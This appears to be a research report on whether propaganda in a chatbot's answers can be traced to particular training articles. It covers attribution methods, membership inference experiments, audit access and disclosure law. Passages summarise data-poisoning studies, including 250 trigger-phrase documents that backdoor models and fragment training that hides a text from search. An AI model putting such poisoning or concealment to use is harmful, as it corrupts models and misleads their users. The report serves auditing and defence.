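The choice of method can determine which article looks responsible. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. The methods used gradients, a model's internal states, embeddings or word overlap. The researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently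 above 75% only for methods of the same type. Across types, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and embeddings.

Gradient and embedding methods produced almost unrelated rankings of the full set of documents. An investigator therefore cannot use a word search in place of influence scores, or safely use one to narrow down the documents before computing them. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the accusation they want to make. Their study does not show which method is right, because they did not compare the rankings with the results of retraining. Agreement between a word search and an influence method would be stronger evidence than either alone, but both can still give a high score to a page whose removal would not change the output.

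### Deleting a text match

The deletion experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to a retraining test for exact text matches. OLMoTrace would have found the exact copies in the original corpus, but a new model trained without any of them still completed about 40% of the passages.

With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, only about 1% of the passages survived. So the wording usually came from the training data, but often from near-copies or overlapping fragments that an exact search would miss. This supports using text matching to find a family of related documents, but it is much weaker evidence that the top search result was the source. The experiment also used 50-token passages that the model had memorised, so it does not show whether a shorter match in an ordinary chatbot answer has any causal role.

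Liu and colleagues then showed that a model can learn a text without training on any long piece of it. They fine-tuned models on specially built data, including short overlapping fragments of a target text. The models completed six texts that did not count as part of the training data under the usual n-gram definition. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because someone had to know each text to build the fragments, but a campaign could use the method to hide its wording from a search. So even if a search finds no match, the model may still have learned the text from its training data.

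### What would settle the question for political slant

Unlike tests on facts and grammar, tests for slant have no correct answer to look for. The closest experiment is in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), for which Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. The behaviours they tried to remove included a liberal lean and a tendency to give answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, the model's activations, a probe and a second language model acting as a judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained.

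For most behaviours, including the two political ones, removing the highest-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. The liberal lean even appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Rosser and Lee think the model had already acquired many of these behaviours before fine-tuning, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. If so, the fine-tuning data contained no real cause of those behaviours for the methods to find.

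They also tested their methods on a case where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made the model behave badly in general, with 6,000 harmless examples. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest. The rate of bad behaviour was 18.7% before removal and 13.9% after random removal.

| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Bad behaviour after retraining |
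|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC removed more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but reduced the behaviour less. Finding more documents of the right kind evidently doesn't guarantee finding the ones that affect the behaviour most. The judge, which read the examples, did best, but the risky advice was easy to spot in this case.

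The results for ordinary behaviours are less certain. A reader who commented on Rosser and Lee's post reported a quick replication in which removing bold type from the right training examples reduced its use, contrary to the original result. The reader also got a very different starting rate, possibly from using different questions. More importantly for tracing propaganda, the experiment covered only fine-tuning data, while a slant from state media would mostly come from pretraining.

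A convincing test would start with a slant whose cause is known. Waight and colleagues showed that further training on Chinese state-scripted news makes a model's answers more favorable to China, but they did not check whether attribution methods could find that news. Researchers could train several models on ordinary Chinese web text with the same articles mixed in at realistic proportions, and several without the articles. If the two groups of models answered differently, each method would have to rank the scripted articles above unscripted ones on the same subjects to pass the test.

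The researchers would then remove each method's top-ranked documents, retrain the model, and compare it with one retrained after removing the same number of random Chinese political documents. They should measure the slant with new questions and repeat the test with different numbers of copies. If removing all the scripted articles changed the model's answers but removing the top-ranked documents did not, the method would have failed to find the cause. If neither removal changed the answers, the slant would have come from somewhere else, such as ordinary web text or post-training.

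## Can tests single out one article, or only a large collection?

Before asking whether an article changed a chatbot's answers, an investigator may want to know whether the developer trained the chatbot on it. Membership inference is a way to estimate this from how predictable the text is to the model. Researchers have since shown that many of the tests with encouraging early results were mostly detecting how old a text was.

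Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen text. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

### Tests that detected dates

The benchmark released with the Min-K% score in 2023 used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as training texts and pages from 2023 onwards as unseen ones. The newer pages can mention people and events that no older page mentions, which makes them harder for a model to predict even if it never trained on the older ones.

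In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out part that the models did not train on. When the training and held-out texts came from the same period, five membership inference tests had AUCs below 0.6 on almost everything except computer code. The researchers then replaced the held-out Wikipedia pages with pages created after August 2023, keeping the models and training texts the same. For the largest model, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.517 to 0.719, and the AUC of a test that uses a reference model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. On average, over 30% of the seven-word runs in the original held-out pages also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer pages.

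A test can score well on texts split by date without querying the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes work by Das and colleagues, whose classifier got high AUCs this way. The finding that GPT-3 had trained on most of a set of 100 copyrighted books has the same weakness, because its threshold came from comparing memorised books with books published in 2023.

Newer benchmarks remove these differences before testing. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched training and unseen texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words did no better than guessing at telling the two groups apart. Of 15 tests that need no labelled examples, the best was the zlib score, with an average AUC of 0.68. On pretraining text, where most news articles would be, it averaged 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs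 shifted by up to 0.42.

These tests may just have been weak. A much stronger one, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models, each trained on a random half of a collection, so about half of them have trained on any given text. The investigator measures how well the text is predicted by the models that trained on it and by those that didn't, then checks which group the target model resembles more.

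Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test these attacks. When each model trained once on the amount of data that a standard rule recommends for its size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, even with 128 reference models. For the largest model it was 0.553. A model with 140 million parameters reached 0.753 when it trained on only about a seventh of the recommended amount. Ten passes through the data raised one model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. For many individual texts, the result was close to arbitrary and could change with the order of the training data.

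Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data of one small model. 713 of these were in the training data, but the model would not readily reproduce any of them. A 90% chance of reproducing the easiest one would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm published *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which reports an experiment whose design rules out differences in date and topic. They repeated the midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens. Ai2 had released the model from just before this stage, along with the data and their exact order, so the team could change only the documents it chose and keep the rest of the stage the same.

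The team assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The two documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and in how predictable they were to the model beforehand. A coin flip decided which of the two entered training. Ai2's own run served as the counterfactual because it used the same data in the same order, apart from the 0.2% of text chunks that the team replaced.

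The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document entered training once. The team had searched the earlier training data for long passages from these documents and removed any overlaps it found. For each document d, it calculated

gain(d) = average log p per token in the new model − average log p per token in Ai2's model

The effect of training on a document is its gain minus its partner's gain. The average effect was 0.0221, so one exposure made each token about 2.2% more probable. The inserted document had the higher gain in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly left a trace.

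That trace was too small to identify most documents. The difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average effect. Comparing inserted documents with unseen ones from any pair gave an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an investigator who wants few false accusations has to use a high threshold, and some unseen documents also had very high scores.

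The results also depended on the reference model. The last column of the table shows how many pairs an investigator would need to detect that a model had trained on a collection.

| Reference model | AUC | Documents caught at a 1% false-positive rate | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2's otherwise identical run | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run on Ai2's data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
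| The published model from before midtraining | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

No outside investigator would have the first of these reference models. The second requires the developer's data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Without a reference model, AUCs ranged from 0.517 to 0.566, with Min-K% at 0.527. Min-K% did better in OLMo-Detect, probably because that benchmark did not match texts on how predictable they were to begin with.

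Collections are easier to detect because random differences between documents partly cancel out. If d is the average effect divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

The first number sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). Here d is 0.0221/0.0309, or about 0.72, so n is about 12.1 and the investigator needs 13 pairs. If the published model is the reference, d falls to about 0.27 and the investigator needs 87 pairs.

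Banaei and colleagues also raised the share of individual documents caught from 3.8% to 8.8% by dividing each document's score by an estimate of its random error. Adding a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%, but this requires unseen documents of the same type. Short, formulaic texts were much easier to detect. With separate thresholds, the original score caught 52% of Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of arXiv papers. The experiment did not include news articles, but short agency reports might be easier to detect, like the posts, and long commentaries harder, like the papers.

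Repetition made a large difference. The average effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of times they entered training, and the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate grew with it:

| Times in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers caught | 6% | 14% | 41% | 79% |

The test therefore began to detect most papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. These percentages are rough because each level of repetition had only about 100 pairs.

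Most of a document's initial effect faded as training continued. Documents inserted near the beginning kept at most 21% of their initial effect. But that effect was larger to start with, because the model's parameters change more at each step early in this stage, so these documents ended up about as detectable as later ones.

The team then put both models through Ai2's full post-training. At the stage corresponding to the released chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC had fallen to 0.697. The size of the effect in each pair after post-training correlated only weakly (0.32) with its size before. An investigator could therefore still detect a collection in the finished chatbot, but might flag different articles from those flagged before post-training.

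It is unclear how well these figures apply to the largest models. The experiment used one small model and only its last 50 billion tokens before post-training, while most news articles would appear somewhere in the trillions of pretraining tokens. Each inserted document also began at the start of a training chunk, which may have made it easier to detect. However, Shi, Xiang and colleagues found that detection improved as models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, though not beyond that.

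### What one flagged article is worth

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations if few of the suspect articles were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 1,000 articles from a propaganda site, and the developer trained on 100 of them. At the rates in the OLMo 2 experiment, the test flags about 4 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The share of flagged articles that were really in the training data is

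(0.10 × 0.038) / (0.10 × 0.038 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.0038 / 0.0128 ≈ 30%

A flagged article is three times as likely as the average suspect to have been in the training data, but it probably was not. The share of flagged articles that were in the training data would be 79% if half of all suspects were, but less than 1% if only 0.2% were. An investigator usually does not know which case applies.

If the 100 articles had each appeared eight times, and the test caught 79% of them, as it did with the arXiv papers, the share would be about 90%. The test could therefore help with stories that a campaign repeats heavily, if the developer did not remove the copies before training.

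### Testing a propaganda site

To test whether a model trained on a Pravda site, an investigator needs comparison articles that the model did not train on. Articles published after the training cutoff qualify, but like the newer Wikipedia pages, they differ in date from the articles being tested.

One solution is to compare articles from just before the cutoff with articles from just after it. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that this can fail if the developer collected a site long before the official cutoff. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would show no difference between them even if the model trained on thousands of the site's older articles.

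The comparison articles also have to be the same kind as the articles being tested. In the OLMo 2 experiment, arXiv papers that had never entered training still gained 0.0421 per token, almost twice the 0.0232 from training on a particular paper, because the model had trained on many other arXiv papers, which made all such papers more predictable. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, in more than 99.9% of trials the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the papers. Comparing Pravda articles with BBC reports could produce the same error if the model had trained on a lot of TASS and RT, and testing more articles would only make the false result look more certain.

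A better comparison would be articles that Common Crawl happened to miss, published on the same Pravda site in the same weeks. But a developer may have collected some of them with its own crawler or trained on the same text from another site.

A test's score depends only on the model and the text, so if thirty sites publish an identical story, all thirty copies get the same score. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests also often flag unseen examples that resemble a training example. They conclude that a test can identify a group of similar items that a model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on.

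Light editing can also make a training text look unseen. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with tokens of similar meaning. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unseen texts, their test flagged only 2.3% to 8.2% of the edited ones. In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on text from a paper's source file raised the probability of the PDF version by only about a third as much as that of the source version. An investigator who copies an article from a website may therefore miss a model's exposure to the version that a crawler saved.

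### Testing a whole collection

Since a site may have published thousands of articles, an investigator can ask whether the model trained on the collection instead of testing each article separately. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes how to do this:

1. The investigator gathers the suspect texts and a set of comparable texts that the developer could not have used.
2. A program calculates many different membership scores for every text.
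3. Using some of the texts, it learns how to weight these scores so that they best separate the two sets.
4. It applies the weights to the remaining texts and tests whether the suspect ones score higher on average.

The method produces a single p-value for the whole collection. With 1,000 texts and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it distinguished the training and held-out parts of the Pile with p-values always below 0.1. But a p-value of 0.1 would be weak grounds for an accusation, since one in ten unseen collections would have a p-value that low by chance.

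The first step, finding unseen comparison texts, is the hardest. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) stresses that the p-value is meaningful only if these texts are unseen and come from the same distribution as the suspect ones. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) shows that the method can give false positives when it compares unseen texts with held-out blog posts that differ from them. It proposes having a language model write new endings for the suspect texts and comparing these with the real endings. The investigator then doesn't need to find unseen articles, but has to separate the effect of training from the difference between human and machine writing.

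*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests random identifiers that already occur in the texts, because anyone can generate more of the same kind for comparison. This makes the comparison much fairer, but the method works only for a site whose pages contain enough of these identifiers.

### Why an unknown false-positive rate matters

Zhang and colleagues argue that even careful comparisons cannot prove that a commercial model was trained on a particular article. The relevant false-positive rate is the chance that a model trained without that article would still give it a high score. Measuring this rate would require training such models, but the investigator has only the finished model and does not know what else it was trained on. Testing other unseen articles gives a false-positive rate for those articles, which may be very different from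 the rate for the article in question.

In one example, half of the models that have not trained on a certain text assign it a high probability because of chance events in training. All of the models assign a low probability to every other unseen text. An investigator who checks the test on those other texts would measure a false-positive rate of zero, but the rate for the first text is 50%.

Publishing a text also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still predict the published version better than a version about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, the forty other pages about the Ardanian minister would make the original article more predictable even if the developer had left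 it out of the training data.

A publisher can avoid these problems by hiding a random code in each article before releasing it. If the model assigns the real code a higher probability than each of 999 other codes the publisher was equally likely to choose, the chance of a false positive is at most 1 in 1,000. That limit holds whatever else the model trained on, as long as nobody copies the code. However, a propaganda site has no reason to help investigators by planting such codes. Zhang and colleagues also accept long word-for-word completions as proof, so Llama's near-exact continuation of the RT article is stronger evidence than any membership score.

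This argument is weaker for open models. The OLMo 2 experiment shows that anyone with the training data and recipe can train a reference model that works almost as well as the exact counterfactual. An investigator testing a commercial chatbot doesn't have the data or the recipe.

### What 250 documents can do

Banaei and colleagues measured only how predictable the documents became, and a 2.2% rise in the probability of an article's words may not visibly change a model's answers about its subject.

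DFRLab's audit cites *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which seems to show how little text a campaign needs. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared.

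A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The smallest model had trained on about a twentieth as much ordinary text, yet it needed roughly the same number of documents.

This is a serious security problem, but it is not evidence about political slant. The trigger phrase was so rare that almost every document containing it taught the same response, and adding more ordinary text gave the model no competing examples. By contrast, many pages discuss whether Chinese elections are fair, and their answers differ. A slant also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a secret phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger. Anthropic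 says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

Experiments on false beliefs suggest that the amount of competing text matters. *Layer of Truth* (2025) gave models further training on a mixture of true and false text. False answers became more common as the share of false text grew, but they exceeded 55% only when that share was 90% or more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500, so several hundred documents about a single claim were usually not enough to make the model accept it.

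In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing slant. They took pairs of rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, mixed in short texts that favoured one over the other, and tested the models on new comparisons of the same two companies. The planted texts made up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the training tokens. The models came to favour the chosen company, and at the higher shares the effect was about the same in models of 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model had trained on 20 times as many planted tokens, so here the share of planted tokens probably mattered more than their number. Post-training removed much of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

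For a model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, like the larger Olmo 3, even the lowest of these shares would be 55 million tokens, or nearly 70,000 articles of 800 tokens each, all promoting the same preference. DFRLab found only roughly 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl, before any filtering by developers, and those pages cover many different subjects.

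## What auditors can do without the developer

Most people who want to trace propaganda in a commercial chatbot cannot see its weights, its training data or any record of its training. The table shows the least access each method needs and the strongest claim a clear positive result would support.

| Method | Least access needed | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again with search turned off | Chat only | The model gives this answer without fetching web pages |
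| Completion test with matched controls | Chat only | The model learned this wording from some copy of the text |
| Comparing languages | Chat only | The answers differ in the way that training on state media would produce |
| Membership test on a collection | Token probabilities | The model probably trained on this collection or on close copies of it |
| Further training on the suspected source | Open weights | Text from this source can change this model's answers |
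| Influence score for one article | Open weights | Training on this article would probably make the answer more likely |
| Searching the training data | Open corpus | This page was in the training data |
| Retraining without the source | Full records | The model would have answered differently without this source |

Finding a page in an open corpus shows that a model trained on it only if the developer used that corpus. An investigator with chat access can also try to test whether a text was in the training data by sampling the model's next words, but this is less reliable than using the actual token probabilities.

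### What commercial interfaces expose in late 2026

Investigators usually work through a developer's API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, because it has more settings than the public chatbot. The APIs for the newest models give users less information and control than those for some older models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not return token probabilities or let users change the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. An investigator therefore cannot request the most probable continuation, as Waight and colleagues did with older models.

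Some earlier OpenAI models return token probabilities, but not reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, users got some from models ranging from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several requests for the probabilities of alternative words ended in server errors. Even when the feature works, it covers only the words that the model writes or lists as alternatives, so an investigator can't get the probability of the next word in an RT article unless that word is among them.

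Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* introduced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why newer versions did not return them. The reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer do and that this is intentional.

Anthropic's *Create a Message* reference page shows that its API has no setting for token probabilities. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, in which the user writes the beginning of the model's answer. Prefilling is the simplest way to run a completion test on a chatbot. Without it, the investigator has to ask the model to continue a text, and the model may instead refuse, paraphrase the text or comment on it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* adds that users cannot turn off the model's thinking, the reasoning it does before it answers.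 That probably weakens tests that sample one word at a time, since the word depends on the reasoning as well as on the article's text.

Retrieval is easier to rule out. In Anthropic's API, web search is an optional tool, and each response includes a search count. An investigator can leave the tool out and check that the count is zero.

Companies also retire their commercial models. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from the last customers who can still submit them, and on 14 January it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. After that, most people outside the company will be unable to repeat an audit of GPT-4o, although OpenAI may let some developers keep using a retired model through dedicated capacity. Yi and Li wanted to test Gemini on a benchmark whose unseen texts dated from March 2024, but the oldest version still available had a training cutoff of June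 2024, so it had probably trained on those texts too. Investigators should save every prompt and answer, because they may be unable to collect them again.

### Is outside access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers may miss serious problems and can seldom explain the ones they find. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and to "outside-the-box" information such as documentation, code and the training data, which matters most for tracing propaganda.

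Later work on membership inference supports them. Zhang and colleagues showed that an outsider cannot measure a test's false-positive rate for a particular article. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the tests that Banaei and colleagues ran without a reference model did little better than guessing, even with access to exact token probabilities.

Those who think outsiders can already do useful audits can cite published results. DFRLab showed that an RT article had reached a Meta model, and Waight and colleagues built their case about Chinese state media from open data, an open-weight model and ordinary access to commercial ones. Neither team needed a developer's permission. Independence matters because a developer that grants access can also choose what to show and set conditions on what auditors publish. Waight and colleagues have released a replication archive, so other researchers can check their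 analysis without asking OpenAI or Anthropic.

The two sides are mostly discussing different claims. Outsiders have shown that state text reaches language models and can change their answers. This justifies asking developers to search their training data for such text. No outsider has shown that a particular website caused a particular answer from a closed chatbot, and current interfaces do not allow outsiders to show this.

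### Substitutes for the developer's help

An investigator who can't access the training corpus can search Common Crawl instead. This assumes that the developer used Common Crawl and that the pages found there survived filtering. Fewer than 4 in 100 archived documents survived it for Olmo 3. The odds for a particular text are better, because many of the discarded documents were copies of ones that were kept. But pages from low-quality sites are probably kept less often than average, and a closed developer's filters may be stricter or looser than Ai2's.

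Auditors who test an open-weight model in place of a closed one assume that both models trained on similar data and memorized it to a similar degree. This assumption is reasonable for material that is all over the web, such as Xinhua reports, but much weaker for a single article, which one developer may have kept and another discarded. A positive result for Llama is a reason to test a commercial chatbot, but doesn't show that the chatbot would give the same result.

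Instead of retraining a model from scratch, an investigator can train an existing open-weight model further on the source's text. The investigator then has to assume that a large amount of text at the end of training has the same kind of effect as a small amount mixed into trillions of other tokens, which probably overstates the source's influence. The test can also understate that influence, because more of the same text may change little if the model has already learned the source's claims. Waight and colleagues avoided this second problem by choosing a model trained on very little Chinese text.

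### A worked audit

Suppose a closed chatbot tells users that Oren Vask, the health minister of Ardania, sold donated vaccines to buy a vineyard. An investigator suspects the *Lowland Herald*, a website that republishes a neighbouring country's state media. This case is invented.

The investigator first rules out retrieval by querying the model through the API with search turned off. The model answers "yes" in 14 of 20 attempts when asked whether Vask did this. It answers "yes" to only 1 of 20 similar questions about accusations that nobody has published. The investigator can now report that this version of the model repeats the story without searching and does not accept just any accusation. The public chatbot may also retrieve the story, so the report should name the exact model and settings.

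The investigator next searches news archives, saved web pages and Telegram channels for the claim's first appearance, and finds a Telegram post of 3 March 2025. The *Herald* published its article a day later, and forty other pages followed within the month. A site can change the date printed on a page, so the investigator relies on copies in web archives, which prove that the page existed when the copy was made. The report may give the earliest known appearance, but it should not call the Telegram channel the author, because an earlier version may have disappeared. If the model's training cutoff were before March 2025, the investigator would have to look for an older version of the story or suspect that the model had guessed.

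The investigator then searches public corpora. They can search Common Crawl's index by domain, as DFRLab did, and use tools such as infini-gram to look for distinctive sentences in open corpora. The investigator finds six captures of the *Herald* article and 31 captures of other pages with much the same text, and can report that the text was available to any developer who used these archives. If the investigator had found nothing, the developer could still have collected the page with its own crawler.

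For the completion test, the investigator gives the model the article's opening and measures how closely its continuation matches the next 50 words. The controls are 99 *Herald* articles on similar subjects from after the training cutoff. Two of them score at least as high as the vaccine article, so

p-value = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03

This is fairly good evidence if the vaccine article was the only one tested. If the investigator tried 30 articles and reported the best, about one of them (30 × 0.03 = 0.9) would do this well by chance. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the p-value for each article must be at most 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. That takes at least 599 controls. The controls are also newer than the article, and unfamiliar names may make them harder to complete, so a long exact match is more convincing than a low p-value.

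With such a match, the investigator may report that the model learned the wording from some copy of the article. Small errors can help narrow down which copy. Suppose the *Herald* misspelled the name of the vineyard's village, and most reprints corrected it. A model that reproduces the misspelling probably learned the text from the *Herald* or from one of the few pages that kept the mistake. A correct spelling is weaker evidence against the *Herald*, because the model may know the village's name from elsewhere.

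The investigator can also test the site's articles as a collection. Without token probabilities, the investigator has to sample words. Testing 100 *Herald* articles against 100 comparison articles takes 200 × 31 × 20 = 124,000 requests, using 32-word excerpts and Yi and Li's procedure with ten samples per word. The OLMo 2 experiment needed only 13 to 87 pairs of documents, but it used exact probabilities and a reference model. An investigator with neither would probably need many more pairs.

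If the *Herald* articles are more predictable, the model may still have trained on the same text elsewhere. The best check is to separate articles that appeared only in the *Herald* from those it shared with other sites. If only the shared articles are unusually predictable, the result is not evidence that the model trained on the *Herald*. If the exclusive articles are too, the investigator can report that the model probably trained on the site or on something that copied it. This check is impossible for a site that publishes nothing of its own, which VIGINUM found to be true of the Pravda network.

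Finally, the investigator asks about Vask in several languages. The model confirms the story in 16 of 20 answers in Ardanian but only 5 of 20 in English. The investigator may report this difference, which is consistent with the model having learned the story mainly from Ardanian text. However, the difference does not show which Ardanian site was responsible, and it may instead be due to stronger post-training in English.

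After all six steps, a fair report would state that the model repeats a false story without searching, that the story's earliest known appearance was a Telegram post, and that the model probably learned the wording from one of several dozen pages, including the *Herald*'s. It should not state that the *Herald* taught the chatbot the story, because nobody has tested how the model would answer if it had been trained without the *Herald*'s page, and the other pages might have been enough to teach it the story.

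Naming the wrong outlet can do serious harm. Search engines and developers may block a site that only reprinted an agency story, along with the site's accurate reporting. The site's owner may even be a victim, such as a company whose pages carry state media text it did not write. The real originator escapes attention. Exaggerating what a propaganda site did is also harmful, because its operators can show the report to their sponsors as proof of success.

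### What the law can compel

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, including post-training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must use. For text that a developer's own crawlers collected, the summary must list the largest 10% of web domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

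The list does not cover ready-made public datasets such as Common Crawl. A developer has to name such a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of its type, such as text, and can describe smaller ones in general terms. For commercially licensed data, the developer only has to confirm that licences exist and state the type of content. It can report the amount of text data as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It does not have to disclose pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, unless the model is trained on them.

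Whether a summary would reveal a propaganda site therefore depends mostly on how the developer got the text. Most web domains are small, so a site with tens of thousands of pages could well be in the top 10% if the developer crawled it directly. If the pages came through Common Crawl, the summary would name only Common Crawl. An investigator could search that archive for the site but would not know which pages the developer had kept. Laundered text would appear under the host's domain, so the summary might list the machine manufacturer whose site matched Chinese state media but not the state outlet. Even if a propaganda site were listed, the summary would show only that the model trained on something from that domain, not which articles or how many.

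The European Commission recommends that developers answer requests about domains missing from the list, but answering is voluntary and the recommendation is mainly meant for copyright holders. A researcher asking about a Pravda site could still cite the Commission's notice, which mentions researchers among those who should benefit from greater transparency.

The obligation has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Older models have until 2 August 2027. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (*The National Law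 Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026), but that delay does not affect the training summary, which is a separate duty.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on up to 242 points.

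Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, did best, with 92.9% for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33.3%. In response to the form's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". These scores measure how well developers completed the form. A developer could get full marks without revealing anything about a propaganda site whose pages it got through Common Crawl.

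Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of data, the period of collection, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law does not require a list of web domains, so a developer could describe a source as "publicly available web pages", and an auditor could not tell from that whether the data included the *Herald*.

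Courts can compel developers to disclose much more. In copyright suits, plaintiffs can ask to inspect the training data itself. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let representatives of a group of authors inspect its data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access. They could take notes but not copy the data. OpenAI also gave *The New York Times* and other publishers virtual machines to search the training data for their articles.

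In November 2024, the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the results of more than 150 hours of searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to work out where their articles had entered training. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the publishers had requested. Losing the folder structure and file names would be just as damaging to someone tracing propaganda.

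People who study propaganda can rarely inspect training data through a court. A newspaper can sue over its own articles, but a researcher has no copyright claim over a Pravda page. Someone falsely accused by a chatbot, like the Ardanian minister, might sue for defamation and ask to see the relevant training data. Even then, confidentiality orders could keep the findings from the public.

### Partial cooperation

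A developer could let auditors query its corpus without seeing it. The auditor would submit an article, and the developer's software would count how many of the article's short word sequences occur in the training data. It would return the number of matching documents, their domains and their collection dates. Infini-gram already answers similar queries on trillions of tokens in milliseconds.

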